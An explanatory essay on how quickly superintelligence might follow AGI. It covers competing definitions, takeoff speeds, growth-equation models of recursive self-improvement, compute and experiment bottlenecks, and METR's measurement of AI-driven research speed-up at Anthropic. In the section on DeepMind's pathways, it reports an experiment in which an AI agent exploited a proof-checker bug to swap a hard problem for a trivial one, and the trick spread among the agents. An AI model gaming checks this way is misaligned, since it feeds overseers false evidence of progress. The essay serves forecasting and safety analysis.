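# How quickly superintelligence could follow AGI, and whether society would notice

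## AGI, superintelligence and the time between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, such as writing, planning, calculating and research. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all of that work. On stricter definitions, it must greatly exceed large organisations of humans. Researchers disagree about where to draw either line.

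Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI within a year or two. In this scenario, a company builds AGI and uses it to speed up AI research, which soon produces a superintelligent system. Most people outside the company are still getting used to AI products from a few years earlier, and legislators are still holding hearings about them. The public doesn't realize that AI has matched human abilities until it has far surpassed them.

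That story contains two claims, one about how long the interval would last and one about who would understand what was happening. Either could be true without the other. Ten years could pass between AGI and superintelligence with hardly anyone outside the industry realizing that AGI existed. Or the transition could take eight months, and the public could understand it fully but have no time to respond.

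The expectation that superintelligence would quickly follow AGI dates back to 1965. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that year that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual activities would design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better or faster. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compared AI progress to a train and human-level intelligence to a stop called Humanville Station, which the train "is likely to swoosh right by." More recently, in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google DeepMind, Tim Genewein (2026) describes the world beyond AGI as a matter for experiment and governance, and no longer just for philosophers.

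### What counts as AGI, and what counts as superintelligence

The classic definition of superintelligence comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. The comparison is with individual people. Companies and the scientific community can do things no single person can, but Bostrom ruled them out because they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

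Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026) defines the terms differently. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of a large group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence has to beat them reliably, in about a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with good enough tools they could first build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, and then no machine could outdo them.

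A system that performs at expert level in all areas, but no higher, falls between AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, but do not name it. Google (2025) described AGI more vaguely, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, without specifying which humans. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a system can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

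Bostrom and DeepMind could disagree about whether the same system is superintelligent. Suppose individual AI models stall near human level while computing power keeps growing. A company could then run millions of copies, organised like an enormous firm, and Genewein and colleagues think such a collective might outperform any human organisation. That would meet their definition of superintelligence, but it is doubtful that it would meet Bostrom's. He allowed for an ensemble of networked computers, but a firm of AIs may be no more of an intellect than a firm of people. DeepMind's writers also take seriously the possibility that AGI could be a collective. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through societies of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

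### How definitions stretch or shrink the interval

In a hypothetical history, AI matches typical office workers in year 0 and top experts in year 2. Six months later it is far ahead of any individual, and in year 3 it outperforms large organisations. The interval from matching typical workers to outperforming large organisations is three years, but it is only one year if measured from matching top experts. Stopping at Bostrom's comparison with individuals shortens either interval by six months.

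| | Superintelligence means far beyond any individual (year 2.5) | Superintelligence means beyond large organisations (year 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI means typical office workers (year 0)** | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| **AGI means top experts (year 2)** | 6 months | 1 year |

The machines are the same in all four cells.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that writers often water AGI down, and that people who expect it within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it. Their forecasts then seem to leave a long gap before superintelligence. One person who predicts AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2035, and another who predicts 2033 and 2035, may expect the same events and differ only in what they call AGI. Cotra has no count of forecasters to support this observation, but it is clear how a weaker definition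 would lengthen the gap. One view she describes put the arrival of AGI two months in the past, which would mean the period between AGI and superintelligence has already begun.

Survey forecasts can shift by decades depending on the target. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference, because full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. The RAND study distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society for this reason. But framing the same target differently also shifted the estimates by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach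 very different conclusions.

Current models far exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Under a strict definition, AI becomes AGI only when its last weak skills reach human level, and by then it may already be much of the way to superintelligence.

An interval that is short because AGI is defined strictly does not necessarily mean a short warning. In the invented history, someone using the strict definition measures one year from AGI to superintelligence, but by the start of that year the public has already had two years with machines as good as typical office workers. Someone using the weak definition measures three years and may sound far more relaxed about the same events. Readers can learn very little from a figure for the interval unless its author states both endpoints.

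### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from AGI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes his three classes of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

The classes matter because they differ in how much people could do before superintelligence arrived. Decades would let humanity adapt and respond as it went along. In a fast takeoff, only preparations already in place would count, and *Superintelligence* warns: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The year-or-two scenario belongs in the moderate class. People would have time to notice that something was happening and start arguing about it, but it is less clear whether they could do much about it.

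Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one possible. His reasons were that money and effort would pour in once AI reached human level, and that at a later point he called the crossover, the AI's own work would drive most of its further improvement. Critics have objected most strongly to the idea of a fast takeoff. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, calls it absurd to expect AI research to go from clearly sub-human to obviously superhuman systems in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* challenged one of Bostrom's examples, in which a new human-level AI becomes much more capable by reading the internet at great speed. The participant asked why the AI would not have read the internet on the way to human level.

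That objection has held up, because developers now train language models on vast quantities of internet text from the start, so no AGI will have that gain left to make. The objections make the case for the fast class look weak. They weaken the case for the moderate class much less, because it gives engineers months or years to do their work.

The meaning of "slow" has changed. Cotra uses "slow takeoff" to mean that the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. She prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology because "superintelligence" is such a slippery term. She suspects that most people who are sceptical of extreme risks from AI expect no takeoff at all, with AI automating scientific research but progress getting only modestly faster or merely not slowing down. Someone who expects a "slow takeoff"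 could therefore mean five years of upheaval or very little change.

### Why smooth progress can still be fast

Progress from AGI to superintelligence could be fast even without a sudden jump, though people sometimes take "no sudden jump" to mean "plenty of time". AI could pass through every level of capability in between and still move too quickly for people who had planned to stop at AGI to do so.

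Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, and that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, grows about tenfold a year. Both curves are smooth, but at these rates computing power per dollar takes a little over eleven years to increase a hundredfold, while effective compute takes two. How much a hundredfold increase in effective compute would improve AI systems' abilities is a separate question. Their paper allows for anything from linear growth in what the best systems can do, which would make the interval between AGI and superintelligence long, to exponential growth, which would make it short.

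AI progress could also speed up without a sudden jump in capability. Training a human researcher takes years. If AI systems could do the same job, Genewein and colleagues write, a company could run twenty times as many of them within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They add that the AI researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, which may not speed up as much. Each new system might then be only somewhat better than the last, as now, with less and less time between systems.

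The same paper questions whether the arrival of AGI would bring a single step change. If AI progress keeps accelerating, which the paper says nobody can rule out, a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be a better description. Some of these changes might not need more capable AI. On the paper's conservative assumption that computing costs fall fourfold a year, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few companies can afford now.

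This is a problem for the idea of one interval with two clear ends. A society that faced a series of changes would have many shorter gaps between them, and would still be dealing with each change when the next one came.

### What the time would be for

The buffer period is the time between AGI and superintelligence in which society could understand AGI and prepare for superintelligence. Most obviously, developers and outside evaluators could test how AGI behaves, and whether it does what they intend, before anyone relies on it to build something stronger. Lawmakers, who today have to legislate for systems they can only imagine, could examine real ones before writing rules. The public could debate whether to go further, and on what terms. Workers and employers would also need time to adjust, because retraining a workforce takes longer than installing software.

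All of this normally happens by trial and error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that an intelligence explosion would force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, and would by default leave no time for long deliberation. Forethought accepts that a superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of the resulting problems, but points out that others will arrive before it does.

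Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative systems emerge in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will come too late to inform decisions. They recommend that governments track many indicators in real time. If superintelligence followed AGI by one year, an annual review might catch AGI only once, or miss it and find that superintelligence already exists.

### Detecting, recognising and responding

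A buffer period between AGI and superintelligence is useful only if somebody notices that it has begun. Noticing involves three separate steps: detecting that something has changed, recognising what it is, and responding to it.

An official who sees that accounting firms have stopped hiring graduates has detected a change, but may put it down to high interest rates. Recognition means working out that AI now does most of what a junior accountant does and is close to doing the same in other professions. Response comes when a ministry changes its training schemes or a parliament passes a law. A government can also respond without recognising what has happened, for instance by treating the missing jobs as an ordinary recession and cutting taxes. Different people can take these steps at different times, so a company's engineers might recognise AGI before the public detects any change.

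Recognition may be the hardest of the three, even for experts. Genewein and colleagues ask, "Assume we were handed an ASI, would we recognize it?" They answer that we certainly would not if we gave it only mundane tasks. A superintelligence drafting emails looks like any other program doing so. Researchers can test for particular skills above the human level, such as chess, but not for general ability. Genewein and colleagues concede that their definition does not supply a usable test, because the comparison would need an enormous human effort over many years. A superintelligence that only just met the standard could also spend a year (a tenth of ten years) on a single trial problem, which is as long as the whole interval in the faster versions of the scenario.

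## Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve itself

In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that if machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 20% better than itself, the successor builds one 10% better, the next improvement is 5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever even 50% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name two ways the argument can fail even after AI has taken over all AI research. Improvements may become harder to find, or the research may have to wait for something that AI cannot supply.

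The dispute is over whether better AI speeds up research more than using up ideas slows it down. Most recent attempts to work this out start from the same equation.

### The growth equation, step by step

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how modellers have adapted it to AI. Jones's version is:

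dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work a company gets from a given stock of chips, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β (beta) is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Because of this, a team of fixed size makes a smaller percentage gain each year. In Jones's explanation, growth stayed steady because better technology let the population grow, which increased the number of researchers.

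With AI, better software can supply the extra researchers itself. Once AI systems do research as well as people, a company's research labour is its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software:

L = C × A

Doubling A therefore doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Over a short period C changes little compared with A, so modellers treat δC^λ as a constant, k. Writing r for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, leaves:

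dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the starting speed, and r determines whether progress then slows down or speeds up. If λ and β are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough to push r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula goes to infinity at a finite date.

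The table shows how long A takes to grow 1,000-fold, starting from A = 1.

| r | First doubling (k = 1 per year) | Last doubling, 500 to 1,000 (k = 1) | Whole 1,000-fold gain (k = 1) | Whole gain from a start four times faster (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.9 months | 2.6 years | 14.9 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 7.8 months | 2.2 months | 3.7 years | 11 months |

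The first doubling takes about the same time in all three rows, so someone watching only the first year could hardly tell them apart.

If k is 1 per year, software starts out getting about 2.7 times as efficient each year, which is close to the present rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Automating research could raise k suddenly, because a company would go from a few thousand human researchers to however many AI researchers its chips could run.

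A fast start (a high k) can affect the length of the buffer period as much as a high r, although arguments about intelligence explosions tend to focus on whether r exceeds 1. When r = 0.8, progress slows over time, but with k = 4 it still achieves the 1,000-fold gain in 3.7 years. Explosive progress at r = 1.2 takes the same time from an ordinary start.

Ord also criticizes A because a 1,000-fold rise in efficiency gives a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. How to model that is still an open problem.

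### Estimates of a software-only explosion

If r is above 1 while computing power and human staff stay fixed, better software alone keeps progress speeding up. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson named this a software intelligence explosion in a 2025 paper and used the record of past research to judge how likely it was. They also use the letter r, but for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ratio passes 1 exactly when the exponent does, but the two numbers usually differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

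Davidson and Tom Houlden then simulated the speed and size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They let the ratio range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Overall, they judged that software alone would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They gave about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in that time.

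The size of the explosion depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and there is little evidence about where those limits are. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain, and based their figure on these people's guesses about the size of the gains. In the discussion of the paper, one author accepted as fair the objection that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allowed, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Wider uncertainty would also make it more likely that an explosion stops early.

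In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI rejects a basic assumption of the equation, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

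An explosion requires gains in both the efficiency of AI researchers and the share of research tasks they can do. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and people must do the rest. On Tadepalli's formula and central values, even unlimited computing power would then raise research output only about sixfold, because the human tasks would limit progress. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times the human-only output. But raising the share doesn't supply more AI researchers, so without efficiency gains the same chips have to cover more tasks. For an explosion, the returns on both must exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles both the efficiency of AI researchers and the ceiling.

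Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the returns on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that drew values from across the range of uncertainty, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

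The 49% is the share of simulations in which progress would eventually keep accelerating. It doesn't measure when that would happen or how fast progress would be. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and for experiments, and a shortage for either could stop an explosion that the AI researchers would otherwise sustain.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is strong enough today for acceleration to sustain itself. They calculated that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From what AI engineers report about their own productivity, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use. But they see ample evidence that it has been rising lately, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the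 near future. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it depends on disputed measurements made inside companies.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with this one because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself this year can become self-sustaining later, as AI takes over more of the research.

### Faster than exponential, without reaching infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite at a fixed date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If A log A replaces A^r, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A stays finite at every date. This formula could plausibly apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. Ord concedes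 that on its own this would be a narrow exception, since even mild duplication of effort could change the result.

His larger correction is that AI systems improve in rounds, whereas the equation treats improvement as continuous. In each round, researchers find an improvement, train a system with it and put the new system to work. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to hear as steps. For AI, a step can last months or years.

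He calls the length of one round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds can fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the gains become. A can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. In his example, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speed, and each doubling also doubles the speed of the AI. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years.

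The arithmetic for software is similar. Ten doublings multiply A about a thousandfold. If each round of improvement produces one doubling and takes three months, ten rounds take two and a half years. If each takes one month, they take ten months. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten rounds take about nineteen and a half months, and infinitely many would take thirty months. But if no round can take less than a month, growth becomes exponential soon after the tenth doubling, and A then doubles every month.

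Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research and would soon stop producing gains. Developing better methods for pretraining, the long first stage of training a large model, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

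He therefore expects progress in any intelligence explosion to speed up while AI shortens each round of improvement, then grow exponentially at a steady rate once the rounds run at machine speed. Later, progress would level off as it neared a ceiling. That ceiling could be the limit of current chips, neural networks or available training data, and it could be well short of perfect intelligence.

Even so, the transition could still be fast. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times faster than it would with human researchers, and so makes a decade of progress every year, without changing the shape of the curve. It matters little to the public whether the curve ever becomes vertical. If rounds of self-improvement stop getting shorter once they take a month, superintelligence could still follow AGI within a year.

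### DeepMind's four pathways

The equations describe one route from AGI to superintelligence, in which AI improves AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, and expect several to operate at the same time and reinforce one another. They also list frictions that could slow progress and, for each, something that might overcome it.

| Pathway | How it could produce superintelligence | What could slow it | What could offset that |
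|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, larger models and more data | Shortage of good data; cost, chips and energy | Data that AI generates; income from AI; greater efficiency |
| New methods | A design that overcomes the limits of today's models | Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come | AI systems that help with the search |
| Collectives of AIs | Many AGI systems that specialise and coordinate | Copies of one model may add little to one another | Specialisation; very fast communication |
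| Recursive improvement | AI research by AI, with each system helping to build the next | Harder ideas, slow experiments, lack of reliable tests | Better hypotheses; more AI researchers; tests that AI writes |

The most immediate obstacle to scaling is a shortage of text. Forecasters cited by Genewein and colleagues expect developers to run out of high-quality human writing this decade, and models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. But a model that uses extra computing power on a problem can produce a better answer than its immediate one, and developers can train the next model on these better answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, became superhuman at chess and Go in much this way. Hardware limits may be harder to overcome, because as models grow, chips spend a larger share of their time moving data rather than calculating.

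New methods are the hardest pathway to forecast, and perhaps the most important if current models have a built-in limit. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher, suspects that they do, because they learn from concepts people have already formed and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. Even so, a large collective of AI systems might outperform human organisations through speed and numbers alone.

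Human organisations outdo individuals partly because their members work in parallel and partly because they know different things. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, because the members are often the same model with different instructions. But an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, so AI groups would need fewer layers of management than human ones.

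Testing is the obstacle to recursive self-improvement that gets the least public attention. A system that improves itself needs to tell improvements from mistakes, and people can no longer check its answers once it surpasses human ability. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents tried to alert the organisers. In a self-improvement loop, errors like that could pass from each system to the next while test scores kept rising.

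Deliberate restraint could slow all four pathways. Governments might cap AI progress after an accident or a public backlash, though economic and military rivalry discourages this. Growth equations do not include such decisions.

### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking. Researchers train trial versions of models and wait for the results, and these trials use a large part of a company's computing power. If thinking and experiments are complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this possibility in 2025. Tadepalli treats it as a way an intelligence explosion could fail, as do Cunningham and colleagues.

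The time experiments take could limit how fast AI improves itself. Suppose a round of improvement takes three months, half spent thinking and coding and half spent waiting for experiments. AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would cut the round to six weeks. That would double the speed of progress, but faster thinking could not shorten the round any further.

One reply is that the experimental half can shrink too. Genewein and colleagues note that more capable researchers might choose better hypotheses and need fewer experiments to test them. More efficient software may also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which income from AI pays for more chips and data. But the speed of that loop depends on how fast companies can raise money and build, and Cunningham and colleagues expect electricity, capital or the growth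 of the wider economy to constrain it eventually. The loop could sustain a transition that takes several years but would contribute little to one that takes months.

I think the compute objection is strong against an intelligence explosion within weeks but weaker against a transition over a year or two.

 Squeezing three years of progress into one requires only a threefold speed-up, which leaves room for a good deal of waiting.

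Delays are longer outside AI research. Forethought expects the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. An AI could therefore become superhuman at computer science well before it made much progress in medicine. Slow experiments might also delay superintelligence, if it is defined as superiority in nearly every field.

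### Ideas that get harder to find

The parameter β in the growth equation already accounts for this objection. The best-known evidence for the objection comes from computer chips. Economists cited by Genewein and colleagues estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

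Growing the human workforce 18-fold took decades. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about fifteen months. According to Forethought, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the total that humans can do. Once the AI total is as large as the human one, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

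That only partly answers the objection, because much of the present growth comes from buying more chips, which a software-only explosion excludes by definition. With the number of chips fixed, the outcome again depends on whether λ exceeds β, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns is very close to that threshold.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, which occurs when r is above 1, is a strong assumption. They agree that growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity.

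Ord replies that a model can be useful without holding forever, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. In the worked example with r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity at five years, but A has already grown 1,000-fold by 3.7 years. If growth slowed after that, the formula would still have been right about the 1,000-fold increase, which is what matters here. Thorstad's criticism therefore counts heavily against predictions of near-limitless intelligence, but less against the claim that AI could go from human level to well beyond it in a year or two, because that might need only a short burst of acceleration.

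### How much intelligence helps

Even a very intelligent researcher has to test ideas. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make progress by picking hypotheses and testing them one at a time. Intelligence in the simulation is the probability that an agent picks the most productive hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. This probability is 10% for an ordinary agent and 90% for a superintelligent one, but a test takes both the same amount of time.

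When the pool contained no useless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one, because even random picks often worked. When three-quarters of the hypotheses were useless, it finished 7.5 times as fast. The advantage grew because the ordinary agent became much slower, while the superintelligent agent went from 12 steps to 13.

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, because intelligence gives a large advantage only on hard, noisy problems, and in the physical world those problems need many slow tests. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

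The size of the advantage depends largely on how Luuk set up the agents. An agent that chooses well 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. Against an agent that chose almost entirely at random, the same superintelligence was up to 82 times as fast. The simulation also leaves out making discoveries by reasoning alone and combining earlier results in new ways, both of which could increase a superintelligence's lead.

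Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, because tests there can run at the speed of computers. AI research falls in between, because its experiments are digital but a large training run can take months. The simulation is more persuasive about the period after superintelligence arrives, when work on new materials or medicines has to wait for laboratories. It also gives some support to deliberate delays. When Luuk made some steps in the digital version wait for authorisation, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

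### The missing measurements

Models can show that full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion, and that a transition could be very fast without one. They cannot yet predict the time between AGI and superintelligence, which would require knowing at least how many doublings of efficiency separate the two and how long each doubling takes. If each takes a month, three doublings take three months and thirty take two and a half years. Nobody knows which number of doublings is closer, because nobody knows how efficiency converts into general ability. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve rapidly at the narrow skills useful in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

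Better data would narrow the range. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish that rate, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord would consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

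Ord doubts that such figures could settle the matter in advance. Progress that is slowing today could speed up later, and progress that is speeding up could slow, so no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is coming or rule one out. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale that ranks players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The most useful signs may be changes over time, such as whether each round of improvement takes less time than the last and how much shorter the rounds could get. The companies that run those rounds are in the best position to know.

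## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let in a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team worked there for eleven weeks, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

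METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal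 systems or its unreleased models.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%. It based this on interviews and records, because nobody could run a second Anthropic without AI for comparison. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

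The assessment describes a company in which people still direct the research, so it can't show directly how fast progress would be after AGI. A company already moving at twice its old pace when it builds AGI would, however, enter the interval with a higher k, the starting speed in the growth equation. METR's figure compares only the average rates before and after October 2025, so it can't show whether the later rate is still rising. That leaves the exponent r almost as uncertain as before, even though Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

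### The index behind the estimate

METR's estimate relies on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. The method, item-response theory, comes from educational testing. It assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on benchmarks from both sets.

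Anthropic's own version, AECI, covers hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The current trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. The points are units of a statistical model, and nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 takes as much added intelligence as going from 120 to 130, so the estimate doesn't show that intelligence is growing twice as fast.

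The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical noise under one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's progress in the past year would have taken about thirteen months at the old pace if the true figure is 1.1, a difference hardly anybody would notice, and almost three years if it is 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate, and the second would be a reason to distrust the 1.4.

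Critics have also asked whether the data show a lasting change of pace or a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model line, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which Mowshowitz argues rules out that explanation. A combination of a jump and faster progress afterward can still fit. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. Only the steeper slope would continue into future years, since the jump happens once.

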